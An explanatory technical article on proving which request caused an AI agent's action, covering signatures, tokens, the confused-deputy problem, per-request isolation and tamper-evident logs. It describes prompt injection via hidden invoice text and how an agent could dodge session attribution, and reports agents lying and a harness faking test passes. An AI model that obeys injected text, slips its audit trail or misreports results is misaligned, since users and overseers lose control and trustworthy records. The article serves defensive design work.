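# Verifying which agent and which request produced an action in concurrent multi-agent systems

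## Why a valid signature does not show which request caused an action

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and take actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or paying a bill. It acts mostly through tool calls, which are structured messages in which it asks another program to carry out an operation. It may also start subagents, which are agents that take over part of the work. A request is the instruction from a person or program that starts the work. An execution is one run of work for one request, and a busy agent has many executions under way at once. An executor is anything that carries out a step of an execution, whether an agent, a tool or an ordinary service. The receiving party is the service or agent that receives a message and must decide whether to act on it.

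The recipient of a message has good ways to check which key signed it, but finds it much harder to check which request led the agent to send it, and through which steps. This difference is barely noticeable while an agent works for one person at a time, but it matters once the agent serves several people with different permissions.

### What a signature, a hash and a bearer token prove

A signer computes a digital signature from the message and a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NIST's *FIPS 186-5*, the US federal standard for signatures, also requires the verifier to have assurance of the signer's identity, of the mathematical validity of the public key (and, for some algorithms, of the parameters behind it), and of the signer's possession of the private key at the time of signing. Without assurance of identity, anyone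 with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be someone else. If the signature checks out and the verifier has all three assurances, the verifier can conclude that the key's owner, which may be a person, organization, device or process, signed this message and that nobody has altered it since, but not why the owner signed it.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the standard for such functions, calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to a message almost certainly changes its digest. Matching digests therefore show, for practical purposes, that two pieces of data are the same, but not who produced them, since computing a digest requires no secret.

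A bearer token is a credential that any holder can use without proving control of a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). Bearer tokens are usually used with OAuth, a framework for giving a program access to resources on someone's behalf. With the resource owner's approval, an authorization server issues the program an access token, which the program presents to the service that holds the resource. A valid token proves that the issuer granted certain access, but not that the sender is the party to whom the issuer gave it. Jones and Hardt therefore warn that an attacker could replay a token that has already been used, or redirect a token to a service it was not issued for. Newer designs bind the token to a key and require the sender to prove control of that key, which stops a thief from using the token. However, *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026)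 points out that this binding restricts only who may present the token, so the rightful holder can still use it for work unrelated to the current request.

### Two messages that look the same

Suppose a company's accounts agent handles invoices for the staff and has one signing key, which the payments service recognizes. Alice is only allowed to read invoice 17, while Bob is allowed to have it paid. Alice asks the agent to summarize the invoice, and Bob asks it to have the invoice paid. While the agent is handling both requests, the payments service receives the message "pay invoice 17" with a valid signature under the agent's key.

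The payments service should accept the message if Bob's request caused it and refuse it if Alice's did, but the service has the same evidence in both cases. The agent has only one key, and the same words produce the same digest. Even the signature can be identical. EdDSA, one of the three signature techniques that NIST approves, needs no random number for each signature, so the same key and message always produce the same signature. Ordinary ECDSA uses a fresh random number each time, so two signatures on the same message differ, but the difference carries no information about whose request caused the message. A bearer token does not identify the request either, because the agent holds Bob's token while serving him and can attach it to a step it takes for Alice.

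A payment that Alice's request triggers can do harm even if Bob wants the payment made. Bob may have told the agent to pay only after the goods arrive. If Alice's request triggers the payment before then, nobody with the right to approve it has done so.

If an agent writes "on behalf of Bob" into a message before signing it, the signature proves that the agent's key signed those words and that nobody changed them in transit. It does not prove that the agent was acting for Bob, so a verifier still has to trust the agent about that.

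### Software, running instance, request and authority

"Which agent did this?" combines several questions. The first is which software sent the message, here the accounts agent as a product with a registered name. The second is which running instance sent it, since the company may run forty copies. The third is which request that instance was working on, and the fourth is whose authority the action draws on. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports from the November meeting of the IETF, the body that writes the internet's protocol standards, that people who design identity systems have often blurred the distinction between a piece of software and a particular instance of it.

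In an OAuth draft submitted to the IETF, McGuinness (2026) describes the common arrangement in which an agent platform registers a single client identifier and runs many concurrent agent instances under it, one for each user session, task or delegated workflow. Services that receive the platform's tokens get only that identifier. Every session "collapses into one identity", so services cannot authorize agents individually and investigators cannot attribute an action to a session after an incident. The draft therefore proposes an attested identifier for each instance, meaning one that a trusted authority vouches for.

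Whether an instance identifier shows which request caused an action depends on what counts as an instance. McGuinness allows it to be an agent session, a task execution or a runtime, and a related draft, IETF (2026), gives a process, a container, a function invocation and a session as examples. If the platform starts a new instance for every task, identifying the instance also identifies the request. If the instance is a long-lived process that serves Alice and Bob together, the payments service cannot tell from a correct identifier whose request caused the action. US standards bodies had not settled this question early in 2026. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks the public whether identity data for an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether identities should attach to specific hardware, software or organizational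 boundaries.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, which is a separate question from whether the request is allowed, or authorization. Flanagan notes that knowing which software made a request tells a service very little about whether to grant it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning which person conferred it. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues go further in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. They would have services ask for proof that a request is authorized instead of asking "Who are you?" They compare shared credentials to a night club that admits people by personal secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the club cannot tell which of the two came in, and the member cannot shut the friend out without changing the code for both. The same problems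 arise when two executions use one agent key, although neither Alice nor Bob chose to share anything.

### Why interleaving makes this hard

An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to produce text or a tool to respond. A concurrent program uses that time to work on other requests. It starts Alice's request, switches to Bob's while Alice's tool call is pending, and returns to Alice's when the result arrives. Both executions may share the same process, memory, network connections and signing key. Only the program's internal bookkeeping, such as a variable or a table entry, links each step to a request. If that bookkeeping is wrong, the program's messages are still well formed and validly signed.

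Such an error occurred in March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users data belonging to others. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, requests shared connections to a cache, a store for quick retrieval, and a cancelled request could leave data in a connection, where the next, unrelated request picked it up. This usually produced an error, but if the leftover data happened to match the type the program expected, it passed as a valid answer. A server change had caused a spike in cancellations, which gave every connection a small chance of returning bad data.

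GitHub's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026), published in February, describes a fault in the TypeScript toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents reach tools. Each client numbers its messages from zero upward, and a server that reuses one transport object for several clients keeps a table linking message numbers to connections. When two clients send messages with the same number, the later entry overwrites the earlier one, and the answer to the first client goes to the second. A related fault misdirects messages that the server sends while it is still working, including questions for the user, so a question meant for Alice could reach Bob's client. GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions ('Race Condition')* (2026) records that, through the same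 toolkit, concurrent requests from different clients could also share authentication context, the server's record of who is calling. Neither advisory reports a payment made for the wrong person, but a server that mixes up its callers' authentication contexts can no longer give a payments service the caller's identity, which the service would need.

When material from both requests enters one prompt, a language model processes it all together, which adds a difficulty that careful record-keeping cannot remove. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that a model's internal representations entangle its inputs, so data loses any label of its source once processed. It then becomes nearly impossible to find which input triggered a later action, especially when the steps cross between organizations that keep separate logs.

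### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy published the first clear statement of the underlying problem in 1988. His paper, *The Confused Deputy*, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The system had a compiler, FORT, in a directory called SYSX. Users ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics on language use in the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory.

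The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users have good reason to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but its code was written before that directory name existed, and some users might have legitimate access there. It could reject the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code its programmers wrote was correct until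 somebody else granted the license.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its license, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of the two. If the compiler had selected the user's authority, its attempt to open the billing file would have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there were kinds of authority other than access to files. Hardy's solution was the capability, a single reference that both names a resource and grants access to it.

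A program in the compiler's position is now called a confused deputy. It has its own authority, and a request leads it to use that authority for something the requester was not allowed to cause. Gallo defines this formally, writing a privilege as a pair (o, r), an operation on a resource. There is a confused deputy when a user U lacks (o, r), a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D executes (o, r) as a consequence of that request. If U is Alice, D is the accounts agent and the privilege is (pay, invoice 17), the payments service could check the first two conditions against a list of permissions. The difficulty is establishing that the payment is a consequence of Alice's request. If Bob, who has the privilege, made the request instead, the payment would be proper, but the payments service would receive the same message. A check that looks only at what the sender possesses therefore cannot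 distinguish the two cases, as Gallo also proves.

A deputy can properly use its own authority to act on a request if the action is within the request's authority context, the set of operations on resources that the request is allowed to cause. For example, a payment gateway can properly move money with banking rights that its customer lacks if the customer was entitled to cause the payment.

Hardy's case was easier than the accounts agent's in one respect. Different parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so the program already separated the two and only lacked a way to pass that distinction on. An agent that has mixed up two executions may no longer be able to tell them apart.

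### Four kinds of executor

Whether a receiving party can learn from the agent which request caused an action depends on what faults the agent may have. If the agent links every step to the right request and reports that link truthfully, a label in the message identifying the request is enough, and the parties only need to agree on its format.

A buggy executor mixes up its requests even with no attacker involved, as the MCP toolkit did. It will put Bob's name on Alice's step and sign the result.

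When a language model is the executor, the typical failure is that its input misleads it. Invoice 17 might contain a line of hidden text telling any AI system that reads it to pay at once. Alice asks for a summary, and the agent reads the line and pays. This is prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that it is hard to prevent because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next piece of text. He calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix them, whereas engineers can repair a classical deputy. The label showing which request led to the payment may still be correct. The payment did arise in Alice's execution, so if ordinary program code outside the model attaches the label, the message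 will carry Alice's name and the payments service can refuse it. If the model writes the label itself, the hidden text can also determine what the label says.

An executor may deliberately attach Bob's request to Alice's action, perhaps because an attacker has taken it over. Ko and colleagues' default threat is a single malicious or corrupted agent. In one of their examples, a compromised financial agent quietly alters a revenue projection, another firm's trading agent makes a large trade based on it, and the auditors cannot trace the trade back. Bucci and colleagues add that agents have been known to break into systems and even to "lie" to finish a task, so an outside attacker is not always necessary. Labels written by such an executor have no value as evidence of which request caused an action, even when their signatures are valid.

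The approaches fall into two families, and each approach works for some of these executors and fails for others. The first family relies on the executor, or the platform that runs it, to keep requests apart. The workaround in the GitHub advisory does this by creating a new server and transport for every request, so that there is no shared table to corrupt. The payments service does not have to change anything, but it gains no new evidence and has to trust that the requests were kept apart. The second family gives the receiving party evidence it can check itself, such as an identifier fixed at the original request, a credential valid for one task, or a proof that ties the action to an earlier step. How much this adds depends on who produced the evidence and on whether the agent could attach it to the wrong action. Ruling out wrong attachment is difficult in the Alice and Bob case, because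 the agent legitimately holds everything that Bob sent it.

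## Running each request in its own isolated environment

An agent cannot attach Bob's authority to Alice's action if it never holds anything of Bob's. The company can arrange this by starting a separate copy of the accounts agent for each request, with its own environment and key, and shutting it down when the work ends. If the payments service then receives "pay invoice 17" under the key of Alice's copy, the message came from Alice's execution, because no other execution had that key.

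This inference does not depend on how the model behaves. Suppose Alice's copy reads the hidden text in invoice 17 and tries to pay. The message goes out under that copy's key, whatever name the model writes into it, and the payments service refuses it. Because each copy handles only one request, a bug in it cannot mix up two. An attacker who takes over Alice's copy can do only what that copy could do, which is read an invoice. The payments service still relies on the platform that starts the copies and keeps them apart, but that platform is conventional software, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a language model.

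### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system stops other processes from reading. Two processes on one machine can usually access the same files and network. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. All containers on a machine normally use the same operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container reach another. A virtual machine behaves like a whole computer with its own kernel, and shares only the hardware and a thinner layer of software with other virtual machines on the same computer. Stronger isolation generally uses more memory and takes longer to start.

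Each copy of the agent needs its own workspace and credential as well as separate memory. If both copies read the same key file, the payments service again cannot distinguish between them. If both can write to the same folder, one request can influence the other even when the keys are separate.

### From launch to the payments service's check

Engineers can already give each running server program, or workload, its own credential. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming workloads and issuing credentials to them. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group that is writing standards for the same purpose. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies SPIFFE and WIMSE to AI agents, which it treats as workloads that repeatedly call a language model. The WIMSE group has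 since adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version.

In the running example, when Alice's request arrives, the launcher (the part of the platform that starts new copies) authenticates her, starts a container and records that this container serves her request and may only read invoice 17. A provisioning component gathers facts about the container, such as its software and where the platform placed it, and compares them with the company's policy. If they match, it issues a short-lived credential that ties a new key to an identifier. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, here the company, and a path that is unique within it. Alice's copy might have the path accounts-agent/run-a, and Bob's accounts-agent/run-b.

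The draft forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. The program around the model holds the key and makes the calls. Hidden text can still lead the model to request a payment, and the program may well send that request, but the text cannot get the model to reveal the key to someone outside the container.

Alice's copy can prove control of its key while setting up the connection by using mutual TLS, a form of the web's standard encryption in which both sides present certificates. The payments service checks that the company's issuer signed the certificate, that it has not expired, and that the caller holds the matching private key. It then looks up run-a, finds a request that may only read, and refuses the payment. If the same message arrives from run-b, the service finds Bob's request and accepts the payment.

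This check fails if a proxy or gateway sits between the agent and the payments service, because these often end the encrypted connection and open a new one, so the payments service receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. WIMSE addresses this by putting the proof in the message itself. The agent sends an identity token, signed by the issuer and containing the agent's public key, along with a proof token that the agent signs with the matching private key. The payments service verifies both signatures. To stop an attacker from replaying the pair, it also checks that the proof token is meant for this service, has not expired, has a serial number that has not been used before, and contains a hash of the identity token. SPIFFE also permits a simpler bearer token, which is weaker evidence of where a message came from.

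In early December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) was offering such identities as a preview. They let an organization distinguish between agents that share a role (a set of permissions), according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. AWS compares a workload's actual environment with a template before it issues a token or certificate, according to 林 (2026) in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. Tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and an administrator can shorten that to as little as one hour.

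Bob's request may take a minute, but the credential in his container stays valid for hours. Its expiry time only limits how long a thief can use it if it is stolen. If the platform reuses the container for another person before the credential expires, the payments service will attribute that person's actions to Bob. Running one instance per request therefore works only if the platform destroys the container and its key as soon as the request ends.

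### Putting an agent's session into an audit log

Programmers' laptops often lack this separation, because the programmer and several agents work in one environment under one account. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026), published on December 1, demonstrates how a company can identify which AWS actions came from an agent on an engineer's laptop, and from which session. Steele divides the task into three problems.

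The first is to detect that an agent is at work. This is usually easy because coding agents set environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts, when they start a tool. For example, Claude Code sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID and Codex sets CODEX_THREAD_ID. Steele's credential helper, a small program that fetches AWS credentials, looks for such variables.

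The second problem is convincing a remote identity provider that the helper's answer is genuine, since an agent could tamper with the helper to make it answer falsely. Steele's solution is App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac with macOS 27. It lets a server verify that a message came from an unmodified copy of a particular application. The helper also authenticates with a key that no other application can use, kept in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware.

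The third problem is getting the information into CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. AWS has a feature for this, trusted identity propagation. AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* explains that it passes on facts about the requester, which the receiving service can use to authorize and log the request. Steele's identity provider adds the agent and its session to the token it issues, and AWS copies them into the log. His sample entry lists the user as "aidan", the agent as "amp", a session identifier, the laptop's serial number, and "env" as the evidence that an agent was present. A company could also write a policy that lets an engineer read certain files but denies the same request from the engineer's agent.

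The environment variables ("Env") are the weak point, because App Attest shows that the genuine helper read them but not that they were accurate. Steele calls the detection "best-effort". A malicious agent could start the helper with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process, and the log would then show the engineer acting alone. An agent could presumably also supply another session's identifier. Steele does not try to prevent this. He observes that agents generally do not hide, and he intends the tool more for improving operations than for imposing restrictions. If each session had its own container, the platform could identify the session by its container instead of relying on what the agent put in the variables.

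### When one user's data or credentials reached another

The documented failures mostly happened in programs that served several users from one process and relied on bookkeeping to keep their data separate. In ChatGPT's March 2023 failure, requests shared a pool of connections to a cache. OpenAI found that the fault might have exposed names, email addresses, the last four digits of card numbers and other payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. It patched the library that managed the connections and added checks that data from the cache matches the requesting user. These checks can catch a mix-up before the data goes out, but they do not give each request its own connection.

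Similar faults have appeared repeatedly in MCP servers. Asana, which makes project management software, took its server offline on June 4, 2025, after finding that users might have been able to see data from other organizations. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug had apparently been present since the server's release on May 1, and that there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

In the TypeScript toolkit, clients could receive each other's answers because they shared server and transport objects. The fix, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* describes, stops the program with an error if a developer connects one server object to a second transport, or uses one transport for a second request in the mode that keeps no sessions, so developers have to create separate objects. In the Python toolkit, servers with an experimental task feature switched on did not check which session had created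 a task, so any client could read the results of other clients' tasks or cancel those tasks (GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026)). Version 1.27.2 fixed this.

Faults that mix up credentials are worse for a receiving party than faults that misdirect answers. HashiCorp's MCP server for Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, can serve many separate customers (tenants), each of whom sends an access token with every request. The server cached connections to Terraform, each holding one tenant's token, and looked them up by session identifier. In stateless mode, however, requests had no unique session identifiers. IBM's *terraform-mcp-server vulnerable to cross-tenant credential reuse in streamable-HTTP stateless mode* (2026) explains that the server therefore reused one tenant's token for other tenants' requests, regardless of the tokens those tenants had sent. As in the Alice and Bob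 problem, Terraform could receive Bob's valid token with an action that Alice had requested.

The default mode, which keeps sessions, had a related fault. According to HashiCorp's bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *HCSEC-2026-23* (2026), the server looked up the cached connection by session identifier alone and never checked that the caller had sent the token used to create that connection. Anyone who obtained another user's session identifier could therefore act with that user's token. Version 1.1.0 fixes both faults. IBM suggested that customers who could not upgrade at once either switch from stateless mode to the default, which still had the session identifier fault, or restrict the server to a single trusted tenant. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16326* (2026), HashiCorp's server for Consul, a networking tool, also reused one client's token for others in stateless mode until version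 0.1.4.

GitHub's MCP server used the wrong user's token in safety checks for its "lockdown" mode, which determines whether text from outside contributors is safe to show to a model. The whole process shared one cache that kept the first user's connection, so the server checked every later user's access to repositories with the first user's token. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* warns that a wrong result could send an untrusted contributor's text to the model without sanitizing it, exposing the model to prompt injection. The fault lasted from version 0.22.0 until 1.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail*.

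On balance, these cases support giving each user a separate environment. The Terraform server had neither fault when each client ran its own copy as a local process, and the TypeScript fault did not affect servers that created new objects for every request. But isolating the agent alone would not have prevented these faults. If Alice's and Bob's agents run in separate containers but call one shared Terraform server, the mix-up happens after their messages have left the containers. Every shared service must also keep the requests apart, and the last one may receive only the identity of the service before it.

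### Cost and agents that serve many requests

Developers share components between requests to save work. ChatGPT's cache saved a database query on every request, and the Terraform cache avoided building a new connection on every tool call. In the safe pattern for the TypeScript toolkit, a server that keeps no sessions registers all its tools again for each request. Full isolation adds the time to start a container or virtual machine, load the agent's data and obtain a credential. That delay is probably minor for a request that takes an hour and can move money, but significant for one that takes a second and only looks something up. A company could reasonably isolate payments and let harmless lookups share a process, provided that the shared process cannot make payments.

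Some agents cannot be divided into one instance per request. An accounts agent might collect approved invoices during the week and pay them in one batch on Friday, on behalf of everyone who approved one. An agent that watches a shared mailbox is running before any request arrives.

For such an agent, workload identity identifies the environment but not the request. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the workload identity exists. Their draft also identifies the user in a separate field of the access token, and requires audit logs to record the user, if there is one, and an identifier for the transaction or request.

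AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, partly solves this problem. According to AWS, before AgentCore invokes an agent, it checks the user's token and issues a new one that binds the user's identity to the agent's. This distinguishes Alice's requests from Bob's, but not two of Bob's requests from each other. Suppose Bob asks the agent to summarize invoice 17 and, in a second request, to pay it once the goods arrive. Both executions can carry the same pair of identities. If hidden text in the invoice triggers the payment during the summary, the payments service receives a permitted action from the right agent on Bob's behalf. To tell the two requests apart, it would need either a fresh instance for each request or evidence that identifies the request itself.

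## Passing every action through a trusted mediator that orders and records it

Some agents have to serve many requests in one environment, like the accounts agent that pays a week's approved invoices on Friday. A company can place a separate component, called a mediator, between such an agent and everything it acts on. Requests to the agent and the agent's calls to the payments service all pass through the mediator. It checks each call, records it in order in a single log and forwards it. The payments service then relies on the mediator's observations instead of the agent's own reports.

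An executor's report about its own work is only as reliable as the executor. In agent frameworks, a program called the harness runs the model, carries out its tool calls and records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. In 19 of 28 runs, one widely used harness, SWE-agent, left out tool calls that the model had made, because it saved neither the replies it refused nor its own refusals. Dai and colleagues then placed a second recorder outside the harness, at two points that no harness can avoid: its traffic with the model, and the processes and files it touches. On one set of runs, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI models given only the harness's record did far worse, and the best of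 them noticed about half of the alterations in another set.

In one experiment, a harness changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the recorder of model traffic, so that recorder stored the false results. A second recorder monitored processes and logged the tests' exit codes, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure. A mediator should therefore observe the action itself as well as the messages about it.

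### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Such a mediator is called a reference monitor, and the source usually cited for the concept is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file or other resource. It must meet three requirements. The system must always invoke it, so that no program can bypass the check. It must be tamper-proof, so that no program can disable the check. It must also be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

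Complete mediation means that no action reaches a resource without passing through the component that checks it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it a design principle that a system must check the authority for every access to every object. Even with complete mediation, the check can be inadequate. In Hardy's story, the operating system checked the compiler's request to open the billing file and still allowed it.

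A company can get complete mediation by controlling who holds credentials. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) prove that every lasting change appears in the record if four conditions hold: changes require the credentials of one component, the effector; no other credentials can make them; the effector must obtain a signed acknowledgment from the recorder before it makes a change; and only the recorder has its signing key. Any change must then go through the effector, which has to wait for an acknowledgment that nobody can forge. In the running example, the payments service would accept only the mediator's key, and the agent would hold no key that works there. The guarantee would fail if the company overlooked even one other service account with payment rights.

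Signing keys can move to the mediator in the same way. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, a trusted kernel holds each agent's private key and signs its trace entries. The paper concludes that a validly signed entry shows that the named agent performed the action. This follows only if the kernel signs what it has observed. If it signs any text the agent submits, its signature is no stronger evidence of the action than the agent's own signature would be.

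### Total order, partial order and concurrent actions

A mediator that handles one call at a time can number the calls. The numbers form a total order, meaning that for any two calls, one comes before the other. This settles some disputes. For example, if one call changes the amount on invoice 17 and another pays the invoice, everyone can agree which came first. However, the order does not show that an earlier call caused a later one.

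In 1978 Leslie Lamport defined a relation that comes closer to causation. Event *a* "happened before" event *b* if both occurred in the same process and *a* came first, if *a* was the sending of a message and *b* its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The relation is a partial order because it does not order concurrent events.

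Programs can track the happened-before relation without synchronized clocks. In Lamport's scheme, each process keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event, and attaches the value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the attached one. If event *a* happened before event *b*, *a* has the smaller number, but a smaller number does not show that *a* happened before *b*. Vector clocks remove this ambiguity by keeping one counter for every process. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when none of *a*'s counters is larger than the matching counter of *b* and at least one is smaller.

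Saying that *a* "happened before" *b* means only that *a* could have influenced *b*. If the accounts agent is one process, all its events fall into one sequence, so Alice's request happened before every later payment, including those that other people requested. To separate the two requests, the mediator must treat each execution of the agent as a separate process, which is accurate only while the executions share no memory.

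Suppose the mediator records the seven events below. Invoice 17 contains the hidden instruction to pay. The last two columns give each entry's parent, the entry that led directly to it, according to two accounts of what happened.

| Position | What the mediator observes | Parent if Bob's request led to the payment | Parent if the hidden text led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's request for a summary arrives | none | none |
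| 2 | Bob's request for payment arrives | none | none |
| 3 | The agent asks for the text of invoice 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The agent asks for the supplier's account number | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | The invoice text comes back | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | The account number comes back | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | The agent asks to pay invoice 17 | 6 | 5 |

The two accounts differ only in the parent of entry 7, not in the positions of the entries. On either account, the parent links form one chain of three entries and one of four, which can interleave in 7!/(3! × 4!) = 35 ways. The recorded order is one of these 35 on both accounts, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The mediator can fill in the parents of entries 5 and 6 itself, because it forwarded the calls and received the answers. To fill in the parents of entries 3, 4 and 7, it has to identify which execution made each call.

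Rhodes and Kang store both kinds of order by recording each event's parent and sequence number. They treat the numbered sequence as one convenient way to write down the partial order. If two events change the same resource, their design requires one to causally precede the other. Each event also contains the hash of a contract, which specifies who the work is for and which operations it may use. With one contract per request, the mediator would refuse entry 7 under Alice's contract and allow it under Bob's. But if the agent chooses which contract to cite, the link between action and request still depends on the agent's claim. If each execution has its own connection to the mediator, tied to one contract, the mediator observes the link directly.

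### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A record can serve as evidence only if nobody can rearrange it undetected. In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest before it. If *e*ⱼ is the *j*th entry, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings, then *h*ⱼ = H(*e*ⱼ ‖ *h*ⱼ₋₁). If someone swaps entries 3 and 4 above, *h*₃ changes and so does every digest up to *h*₇. Anyone who kept the original *h*₇ can recompute the chain and find the mismatch. Someone who doesn't control the record has to keep *h*₇, because whoever controls the whole record can change an entry and recompute every later digest.

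*KYA* (2026), a trust layer for autonomous systems, keeps a separate chain for every invocation of an agent, so Alice's entries and Bob's would not interleave. The program that adds an entry still has to choose the right chain. KYA's chains use HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key, so anyone who can check a chain could also forge one.

Checking one early entry in a hash chain requires all the later ones, including those about other people's requests. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log's keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. To show that an entry is in the log, the keeper sends the neighboring digest at each level: three digests for 8 entries, or 20 for about a million. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to agents, cites an earlier demonstration that a 3 KB proof is enough for a log of 80 million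 events.

A signed root commits the keeper to one state of the log, and an inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to that state. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) points out that continuity between two states needs a separate check. A consistency proof provides this check by showing that the later log begins with the entire earlier log.

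*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Merkle log of agents' actions. An agent signs an event containing its identifier, an action identifier, the time, an action type such as "approve_invoice" and a hash of context such as the policy version. The log hashes each event with the prefix 0x00 and each pair of digests with the prefix 0x01, so that nobody can pass off a digest from inside the tree as an event. At intervals the log signs its root with the number of entries, the time and a counter. A separate proof server supplies inclusion and consistency proofs, which let the recipient of a call verify the caller's earlier actions.

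Agents write and sign their own events, and this log only fixes their order. The event format has no field for the request that caused an event. In their worked example, a US government security approval, Malkapuram and colleagues add a pointer from each event to the previous one, which suits a workflow whose steps run in sequence. But an accounts agent with two open requests could link its payment to Bob's request when Alice's had caused it, and every proof would still verify. The paper gives no measurements.

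### LogAct

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, a system from Meta, build the whole agent around a shared log, to which components can only add entries. They split the agent into four kinds of component, which communicate through the log. The driver sends input to the model and appends the action that the model proposes, which they call an intention. Voters check the intention, and the decider counts their votes and appends a commit or an abort. Only after a commit does the executor carry out the action and append the result, which the driver then feeds to the model. (In this system "executor" refers only to the component that performs approved actions.)

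| Entry | Who may append it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, including users' requests | People and agents outside | Driver |
| Model output | Driver | Driver, sometimes voters |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, sometimes voters |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Privileged administrators | All components |

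The log enforces these permissions by entry type. This is necessary because the executor runs model-written code, which Balakrishnan and colleagues assume may do anything. They consider harmful actions that the voters approve by mistake. If the action damages only the environment, the log still matches what happened. If it alters the executor, the executor may report false results from then on, but the log still holds the approved intentions, which someone can compare with the environment. The worst case is an action that alters the voters or the decider, or writes entries in their name, because no later approval can be trusted. Running these components on separate infrastructure under separate identities prevents this, so a commit entry is evidence that the decider approved the action, even if the executor has been altered.

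In the evaluation, the voters and decider ran in separate processes from the executor, but the driver ran together with the executor. Code in the executor could presumably have added intentions in the driver's name, although those intentions would still have needed approval.

Keeping the log took little storage or time. A 30-second task, writing and running a small C program, produced about 80 KB of log, of which 70 KB was the agent's standing instructions. The model took up most of the 30 seconds. The recorded order also helped after a failure. The researchers stopped an agent that had processed 1,184 of 2,000 folders. A second agent read the first one's intentions, checked the output file, and finished the other 816 without repeating any.

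On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, a rule-based voter cut successful attacks on an older model from 48.2% to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the first, raised completion back to 78.4%. Average time per task rose from 6.7 to 12.2 seconds. These figures overstate how well the rules work, because another model wrote them after reading the older model's runs on the benchmark.

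LogAct is weaker at attributing actions to requests. Its published entry format has a position, a time and typed content, but no field for the request behind the entry. If mail arrives while the driver is waiting for a result, the driver holds it and includes it in the next call to the model. Alice's and Bob's requests can therefore enter the same model call, and a reader of the log cannot tell whether Alice's request, Bob's request or both led to the next intention. Giving each request its own agent would solve this, since every LogAct agent has its own log.

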